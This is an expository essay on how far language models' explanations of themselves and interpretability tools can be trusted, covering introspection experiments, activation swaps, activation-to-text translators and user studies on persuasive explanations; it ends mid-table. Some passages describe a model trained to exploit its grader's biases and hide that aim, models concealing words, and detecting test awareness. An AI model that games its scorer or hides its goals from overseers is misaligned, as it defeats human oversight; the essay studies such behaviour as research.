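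Training a model to explain itself can also alter its behaviour. The researchers penalised such changes but did not eliminate them, and on about a fifth of the questions the model no longer gave the same pair of answers with and without a hint. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. It was trained to say that removing the hint changes its answer, which is now false. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The researchers call this tendency introspective coupling. The figure was 82 per cent in a test of whether the model's judgement of a moral dispute depended on who told the story, and 63 per cent in a test of whether its refusal of a request depended on the user's stated role.

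A model that only imitated its training data would have repeated the old explanations. The new behaviour might also have been easier for anyone to explain. To check, the researchers trained a second copy of the original model on the first one's new behaviour and explanations. The second copy explained that behaviour correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, less often than the first model did. This is close to the test needed to show privileged access, because the second copy started with the same weights and learned from the correct answers.

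Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions without showing it any explanations of those answers. The model then explained its answers correctly 90.5 per cent of the time, while a model that had learned to explain hints but had never seen the nonsense questions could predict these explanations only at chance. A sceptic could suggest that explanations and behaviour agree because learning to give an explanation changed the model's behaviour to match, but that does not explain this result.

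The researchers also copied activations from one question to another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network, so answers and explanations seem to draw on much the same activations, as in the experiment with fictitious characters. The correlation was 0.527 in a model trained without the penalty on changes in behaviour, whose explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

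However, the explanations state only that a hint made a difference, which a model could work out by calculating what it would answer without the hint. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model observes its own reasoning. They also have not fully determined the limits of the coupling. In one experiment it appeared when at least about 70 per cent of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour, but other results suggest that agreement is not the only factor.

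### Injected concepts

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested grounding by changing a model's internal state directly. To find a pattern for "dust", he recorded a Claude model's activations on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. He could then inject the concept into a later conversation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the normal activations in one layer, v is the pattern and α is the strength of the injection. The model was told in the prompt that a researcher might inject a thought, and was asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

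An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before using the word for that concept. The last condition excluded cases in which the model learned of the thought by reading its own output. In one such case, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

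Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. It never claimed to notice an injection in 100 trials without one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3 per cent. If a model reports 20 of 100 injections and gives no false alarms in 100 other trials, its "yes" is excellent evidence of an injection, but 80 of its 180 "no" answers are wrong.

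Results varied with training. Models that had only learned to predict text gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse less also gave many false alarms. Lindsey adds that the experiment could not show whether Opus 4.1's descriptions of an injected thought as intense or intrusive were accurate.

One mundane explanation is that an injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports this effect in a small Llama model, which also became more likely to say that humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey had checked for the effect in Opus 4.1 by asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and did not find it.

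Singh and colleagues' stronger objection is that the model may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

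A model could not identify the concept as dust from a general sense that something is wrong. But the injection also makes the word "dust" more likely, so the model could detect an anomaly and then fill in the first word that came up. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald similarly argue that detecting an injection and identifying it are separate. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they found that models often make up the concept.

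This combined explanation accounts for most of the results, but the reports are still grounded. The prompt was the same with and without the injection, so the answer depended on the internal state. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. They would not call this introspection, because nothing in the system represents its own state. The report would still be grounded, just as a smoke alarm's sound depends on smoke even though the alarm has no concept of smoke. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether there is a fire. But a reader who wants to know why a model refused a loan needs the content of the report to depend on the process too, and the injection experiments give much weaker evidence of that.

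Lindsey's experiment with planted words resembles the swapped photographs in choice blindness studies. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Nothing in the visible conversation had changed, so the model must have used some trace of its earlier internal state. That trace may have indicated only that the word fitted what came before. Someone who tampers with the trace can also make the model claim a word it did not choose.

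### Signals that do not reach the report

A model can also contain the information needed for a report without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answers normally denied that anything had happened. But the answers the researchers decoded from its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

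Generic anomaly detection does not explain all of this, because the signals also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the document, they carried 1.05 of the roughly 3.2 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts every time.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) looked for such reports in eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and found none better than chance. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation while it worked on an ordinary test question, then asked whether anything had changed. In other runs, he asked whether anything had changed without having altered anything. He scored how well the answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect. Over 11,216 pairs of runs on two of the models, the score was about 0.5007. The other six models had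 far fewer usable pairs, so the evidence about them is less precise.

The activations of those two models contained information about whether a run had been altered. A simple classifier reading them at the altered layer identified altered runs 95.8 per cent of the time in one model and 75 per cent in the other. A few layers later, it made no errors on 48 test examples from either model. Ferrara also trained a copy of one model to report such changes. It was right on all 100 unaltered runs and all 100 altered runs, using alterations that were not in its training data. So an insensitive test does not explain the lack of accurate reports.

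Some information from inside these models may still reach their output. One model's answer was always that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence was lower when something had, and that confidence alone scored 0.647. Ferrara's finding is also compatible with Lindsey's, since Ferrara's models were smaller and many of his alterations did not correspond to any concept that a model could name. Lindsey too found that Opus 4.1 detected random patterns less often than concepts, in 9 of 100 trials, and only when the patterns were stronger. The prompt may also matter a great deal, as it did for Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

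### Training models to report on themselves

If the information is present but does not reach the report, training may be able to connect the two. Some training does this as a side effect. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* quotes one such model as saying, "The code I write is insecure." Nobody had taught it that sentence, and a second-hand stereotype about language models would not explain why the original model did not say it too. But the sentence describes a general tendency, so the model may have learned a description of the kind of character it was playing, without any access to how it wrote a particular line.

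Models report on themselves more accurately when they are trained directly to do so. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work in which trained models detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts, none of which they had seen in training, with no false alarms. In the study by Plunkett and colleagues, training models to explain some of their choices also improved their explanations of other kinds of choice, at least to some degree, which is hard to attribute to memorised answers.

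Singh and colleagues set trained models aside because training may add a special-purpose mechanism, whose reports would not be evidence of a general ability. This is a fair objection to claims about what language models can do by nature, but it matters less to someone who wants usable reports, since a single-purpose instrument such as a thermometer can still be useful. That person does need to know what the mechanism covers. Ferrara's trained model could report one class of alteration at one layer, and its perfect score on that task does not show whether it could explain a refusal.

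Training also creates a new way for a report to be accurate without depending on the state it describes. A bank could train a model to give income a large weight and, separately, to say that it does. The model would then keep saying so even if the weight later changed. Researchers call this causal bypassing. One remedy is to alter the state during training and count a report as correct only if it changes too. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that training with such interventions reduces the problem for simple internal signals. It leaves open whether the models have privileged access to their own states, and suggests testing this by training a different model to predict the same responses.

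The bank could run both checks on its own model. It would change how much weight the model gives to income, without changing the model's training on explanations, and see whether the stated reasons change to match. It would also give an outside model the same files and past decisions and ask it for the reasons. If the outside model explained the decisions just as well, the bank could still use its own model's explanations to predict decisions, but it would have no evidence that they contained anything an observer could not have worked out.

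## Checking an account by looking inside

Investigators can also set aside a system's explanations of itself and build their own account by studying its internal parts. They look for candidate parts, propose what each one does, change a part, and check whether the system's behaviour changes as they predicted. Harvey's experiment on the veins followed these steps, and Thompson's experiment on his circuit was a simpler version. The last step matters because a part can appear to do a job that it does not do.

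### Finding parts in a language model

Examining a language model unit by unit is difficult because a single unit usually contributes to many unrelated patterns. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units, so the features have to overlap. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a common remedy, a second network called a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the model's activations by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a point of grammar. Training does not reward this, so afterwards a person or another model has to label each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it most.

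Researchers can test a label for a pattern of activity inside a model by using it to predict where the pattern will be active in new text. If the pattern is active in recipes and the test includes no other text about food, the labels "food" and "cooking instructions" will do equally well, even though they would lead to different predictions for a restaurant review. Even if a label's predictions are always correct, they do not show how the rest of the model uses the pattern.

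To find out whether a pattern inside a model contributes to its answer, researchers have to intervene. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In a 2025 study that Šekrst and Geld use as their main example, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers found a pattern for Texas that became active before the model answered. When they replaced it with a pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas pattern had played no part, the model should still have answered "Austin".

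The patterns in that study came from a substitute network the researchers trained to imitate the original in a form with readable parts. Like the robot Sally, a substitute can match the original's outputs but calculate them differently. The intervention reduces this worry because the original model produced the output "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld think some of the worry remains, since the parts the researchers manipulated still belong to the substitute.

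### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from words, so their patterns need no labels. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a model's activations make it more likely to write, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change at one layer alters the activations at the last layer, and averaged this over many positions in a thousand texts. Leaving out some rescaling, the lens calculates

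scores = W × J × h

where h is the list of activations at one point in the text, J converts it into its average effect on the last layer, and W is the model's own fixed conversion from the last layer into a score for each word. The words with the highest scores are the readout.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions spiders, "spider" appeared in the readout from the middle layers. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then recalls its legs. To test that, the researchers exchanged the amounts of two patterns in the activations. If there are 5 units of the spider pattern and 1 of the ant pattern, the exchange is

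h′ = h − 4 × spider + 4 × ant

and everything else stays the same. The model then answered "6".

This is better evidence than a change to some other answer would be, because damage can change an answer in many ways and the account predicted this one. A damaged model might still produce 6 by luck, since animals have only a few common numbers of legs. The researchers therefore tried 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The predicted answer ranked first for 54 per cent of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the other cases, the model may have reached its answer by another route, or the pattern for the word may not have closely matched what the model was using.

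The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the spider pattern works only because it already contains some of the pattern for 8. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model used the animal to find the answer.

They also tested whether the same swap would work for different questions. As predicted, replacing France with China changed the capital, the language and the continent in the model's answers. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the predicted answer ranked first in 76, or 40 per cent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst, and most failures involved words that had appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap.

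The part of the activations that the lens can express with a couple of dozen words accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variance, but it has a disproportionate effect on answers of this kind. For 90 questions, the researchers built a pattern for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a component that lens words could express and a remainder. Swapping the first component produced the predicted answer 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from acting through the lens words. The account therefore covers much of how these models answer short two-step questions, but leaves most of their internal activity undescribed.

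The title refers to a neuroscience theory that a thought is conscious when many processes in the brain can use it at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that some of the model's representations work in a similar way, and take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that while they discussed the study with one of its researchers, it was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

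### A misleading word in the readout

In one case from the same study, the obvious reading of the lens is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was evident but never named. "Spanish" appeared in the readout while the model continued a Spanish passage, so an observer would naturally conclude that this representation was making the model write in Spanish.

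The researchers replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" throughout the question. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so the readout did not show which tasks depended on the representation. Finding a word in the readout is therefore not enough to establish what its representation does. The swap covered only the question, so the representation may still have influenced the model elsewhere in the passage.

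An empty readout can also be misleading. Language models can break lines of text at about the right column, which requires some measure of each line's length. In eleven passages, numbers were almost completely absent from the lens while the model did this, but appeared when the researchers asked it for the number of characters. Changing the lens's numbers from the forties to the sixties changed the model's answer but not where it broke the line. An auditor who relied on the lens alone would have wrongly concluded that the model was not tracking length.

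### Maps that do not depend on the network

Researchers had already found that convincing pictures of a network's workings could have little to do with the network. A saliency map, for example, colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of making these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map of a bird photo still outlines the bird, the map mostly reflects the photo rather than anything the network learned.

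Some methods for mapping which parts of an image a network relies on failed when researchers tested them. Guided backpropagation, for example, produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the network's upper layers, whereas plain gradient maps changed. In another test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real relationship between image and label for a map to show. The failing maps had looked right because people expect a network to rely on the object, and a simple edge detector also outlines the object. Even a map that passes both tests may highlight the wrong parts of the image.

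### A microprocessor running three games

Methods for studying brains are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer to compare their results with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic.

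Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. This let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip and record every transistor while it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*, which gave them far better data than anyone has about a brain.

Neuroscientists often look for cells whose activity varies with something in the outside world. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors, comparing how often each one switched on with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few showed a strong relationship. The five they present as examples had no direct role in setting the brightness, and the relationship probably arose because the transistors switched on more often at some stages of a game than at others.

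They also removed each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. An investigator who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

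Each transistor on the chip helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and none is specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Removing a transistor stops any game that needs its operation while starting up. The investigator would be right that removing the transistor stops *Donkey Kong*, but wrong to expect every other game to run without it, because a fourth game that needed the same operation would also fail.

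The experiment went wrong even though it was an intervention. Removing a part can show that a system needs it for some task, but not why. Cutting a radio's power cable, for example, also silences it. Gurnee and colleagues run a more informative test, in which they replace one piece of information with another and predict the new answer. They also try the same swap on several questions, much like testing the damaged chip on a fourth game.

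Some of the failure came from the choice of task. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Some of their other analyses partly succeeded. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. Brains also differ from chips in many ways, so these methods might still work on a brain. But anyone who relies on them needs a reason to think so, because they failed on a simpler system with complete data.

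### Organs, modules and stories

The chip at least had parts with definite jobs, because people had designed it. Flint argued that search has no reason to produce such parts. Critics replied that evolution is a search too, and the animals it produced are easy to understand on a large scale. Food passes along a tube with organs attached, muscles pull on bones, and the brain directs movement. Someone who knew only that evolution had assembled trillions of tiny machines might have expected the result to be incomprehensible.

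The critics also offered a reason why search would divide a system into parts. Evolution and training improve a system through many small changes, and a change is less likely to do damage if its effects stay within one part. A system with separate parts can therefore improve more easily than one where every part affects every other. On this view, Flint's argument that comprehensible programs are rare applies better to picking a program at random than to a long series of improvements.

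Flint agreed that bodies and networks are modular to some degree, but said people also need stories about what the modules do. Researchers had identified somewhat separate parts in networks that recognise images, but still found it very hard to work out how those networks operate. Similarly, doctors know what the stomach is for, but they often find out whether a drug works only by trying it.

The microprocessor study supports Flint's answer, because Jonas and Kording had a modular system and a perfect wiring diagram, and their methods still did not reveal how it worked. The language-model studies support part of the critics' case. The separate paths that Anthropic traced in Claude's addition and the pattern for spiders have functions that people can describe, although nobody designed them. How much of a model divides into such parts is an open question, since even Thompson's much smaller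 circuit did not divide so neatly.

If the stories are missing, one could try to find them by search too, generating many explanations of a system and keeping the best. Flint doubted this would work because he could not see how to score an explanation on whether it correctly describes how the system works.

### Translating activations into sentences

Tracing a single answer by hand takes a great deal of work, so researchers have since trained a second network to describe the first network's activations in ordinary language. *Explaining to humans*, a Conscious Entities blog post about earlier research at Google, presents an old objection to this approach as a dilemma. If engineers train the explaining network, they will not understand how it works, and every doubt about the first network will apply to the second. If they write an explaining program by hand, they must already understand the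 first network.

The post answers that an explainer can still help people identify faulty systems, even if it cannot show that a system is reliable. A person who learns that a classifier relies on snow can recognise the fault without knowing how anyone found it, and can confirm it with new photographs.

A stronger reply is that people can trust a translator without understanding how it works. Someone who speaks no Japanese can test an interpreter on letters whose contents she already knows. This stops the regress, because she doesn't need a second interpreter to check the first. But her test covers only letters like those. Similarly, how far researchers can trust a translator of activations depends on which known facts they have tested it against and how closely those facts resemble what they want to learn.

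The main methods differ in where they get correct answers for training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes these answers from a slower procedure that people already accept, such as running a model on many texts to see what activates a pattern. It then trains a network to predict the procedure's result, so the network will also learn any mistakes in the procedure. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that receives a question in words, with activations from another model inserted at marked places, and writes an answer. Researchers train these oracles on questions whose answers they already know, for example because they wrote the instructions that the other model was following.

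*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs no correct answers for training. It uses two altered copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single point in a text and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic explains that the researchers cannot check a description directly because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes.

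They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E / E₀

where E is the average squared error of the reconstruction and E₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the FVE is 0.7. The finished systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score rose. The researchers therefore began by training the verbalizer on summaries of the text the model had been reading, and later penalised it for moving too far from that style. They also checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor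 seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the right activations. They imagine a verbalizer that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, someone could replace the second part with a false statement about the state's purpose, and the score would fall only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

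Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more harm on average than deleting false ones, which suggests that the score depends to some extent on whether claims are true. But deleting false claims on a related subject also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, and both tendencies were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same order would be expected if the reconstructor simply benefits from words close to the right subject. The experiment also tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

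Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other checks besides the score. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then completed the rhyme to match the edit. In another case, the model reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate method of tracing causes gave the same result.

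The descriptions also led to a discovery that people could confirm without interpretability tools. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

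A harder test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. An investigating program equipped with a verbalizer could discover the model's hidden aim without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not help it do this. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so some of its account could have come from what it had already learned. A verbalizer for a later layer mentioned particular habits that resulted from the scoring program's biases, but not the biases themselves.

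*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had each learned to conceal a different word. The verbalizer was made for the original model, without exposure to the altered ones. When applied to one altered model, it named another's word at no more than 2.8 per cent of positions. The models received the same user message, so a verbalizer that only restated it could not have told them apart. The figure measures false alarms, not how often the verbalizer missed the right word.

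### Invented details

Verbalizers also produce false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with the text the model had read, they found such claims at what they call a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that was not in the passage. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several points in the text. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and treat them as hypotheses.

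Many of the descriptions may be summaries of the input text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions from another model's verbalizer. Pairing different models this way cancelled roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the improvement that reinforcement learning had produced. If the descriptions were mainly about something peculiar to one model's processing, the other model's reconstructor should have done worse than it did. Anurin also found that the descriptions relied heavily on invented quotations.

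*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tried to reduce the inventions by having another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Fifty further rounds of training made claims about the text considerably more accurate, but the descriptions became less useful for steering the model. Applying the same rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague, since vague claims are less likely to be false. The judging model could check only claims about the text, so a verbalizer could learn to quote accurately and still be wrong about why the model gave its answer.

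Activation oracles can also produce made-up explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, and it gave an irrelevant explanation about choosing memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also raise or lower the oracles' test scores by about 10 per cent. The researchers consider these made-up explanations harder to spot than a verbalizer's, because the question itself gives the oracle material for a plausible answer.

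The claims people most want from such a tool, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, are the hardest to check. On 10 of 16 standard tests, the tool's descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's transcripts. On seven of those 10 tests, the model had never written that it suspected one. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned tests less often, or no more often. The descriptions also changed as expected when the researchers altered the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its apparent awareness of being tested.

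Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but point out that a state representing artificial wording or an exam format would pass the same checks. The two false alarms among 50 ordinary coding transcripts are consistent with this objection, because both came from conversations about designing tests. The verbalizer may have picked up the conversation's subject rather than a belief about the model's own situation.

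The proposed remedy is to edit only the doubtful claim. An investigator could change "this is a test" to "this request is oddly worded" and compare the two reconstructions. If they are the same, the score does not support the claim about a test. If they differ, she can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves more as it does with real users.

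## Explanations that persuade without informing

Few people who receive an explanation can test it by editing a model's activations. They read it and decide whether it convinces them. How much their conviction shows depends on how often false explanations convince them too. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, makes this exact:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false)

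Suppose one explanation in five is true, and true explanations convince a reader 60 per cent of the time while false ones convince her 30 per cent of the time. Only one in three of the explanations that convince her is then true, so a convincing explanation is still probably false. If false ones also convince her 60 per cent of the time, the proportion stays at one in five, and being convinced is no evidence that an explanation is true.

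Most experiments measure whether people accept a system's answers, because researchers know which answers are right but rarely know which explanations are true. An explanation can be true even when the answer is wrong, as when a system accurately describes its own bad reasoning. But users mostly want an explanation to help them decide whether to accept the answer, and the experiments test that directly.

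### Agreement with right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the program was more accurate than the people it advised in the early studies that seemed to show explanations improve decisions. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the program's help. The program alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time, so people would have done better to accept all of its answers.

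When a program is usually right, anything that makes people accept its answers more often looks helpful. Suppose a program answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. On average, people make 4.2 more correct decisions on the questions the program gets right and 0.8 fewer on the questions it gets wrong. This is a net gain of 3.4 correct decisions, even though people are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the program were right only half the time, there would be no net gain.

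Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and programs were about equally accurate. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, helped by a program that was right 84 per cent of the time, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, helped by one that was right 65 per cent of the time. Some saw only the program's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was words highlighted by LIME or a researcher for the reviews, and a short written argument for the law-school questions. Each condition had around 100 people.

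On all three tasks, people working with a program did better than either did alone, but adding explanations produced no significant further improvement. Accuracy on beer reviews was 89 per cent with the confidence score and 88 per cent with LIME's highlights added. These averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer improved people's decisions when the program was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made decisions worse on the beer reviews and the law-school questions, though not on the book reviews. Most of the program's mistakes about books were easy for people to see, which may have made participants warier.

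The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the program was unsure. People then agreed less often with the doubtful recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting a recommendation helped only if they then worked out the right answer themselves.

### Explanations written by language models

Highlighting words is a cruder way to persuade than writing a fluent paragraph. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers got the explanations for Theta's answers by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and they added links to real sources to some answers.

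| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones even without an explanation, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more for right ones. Averaged over both kinds of answer, people's accuracy rose from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent with explanations alone, and to 52.6 per cent with sources alone.

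Explanations also made people less curious. After a wrong answer with neither an explanation nor sources, 65.3 per cent wanted to ask a further question, compared with 27.6 per cent when Theta's answer came with an explanation. Sources helped, although 189 of 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent when they did not, but those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with.

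*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw R1's full chain of thought and another saw a summary of it. Two more groups saw text from a second model, one group seeing arguments for the answer and the other seeing arguments both for and against it.

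| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Half the answers were right. When participants read a one-sided argument, they accepted right and wrong answers in a ratio of 74 to 58, so an answer they accepted was right only about 56 per cent of the time. The figure was about 53 per cent without any explanation and 59 per cent with arguments on both sides.

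Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures for the full reasoning do not support this. Seeing the full reasoning increased people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as seeing arguments for and against did. The evidence for two-sided arguments is also weaker than it looks, because each group had only 25 people. Each percentage for wrong answers therefore rests on about 100 judgements, and a gap of seven points between groups could easily arise by chance.

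Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 per cent of the full chains of thought, although the arguments were written by a different model that had played no part in producing the answers. People accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6 per cent when they did not, but their judgements were correct more often in the second case (66.7 per cent, against 55.8 per cent). Confusing reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers, so readers who distrusted it were often right. They would lose that clue if a developer trained the model to write more polished reasoning.

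### Flaws that readers miss

A reader can still catch an explanation that contradicts itself. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it did not. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, which had arisen by accident, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

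Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted flaws in a model's step-by-step moral judgements of scenarios that combined a picture with a short text. They removed a necessary step from some judgements and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. Each of 800 people read one judgement and said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

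| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
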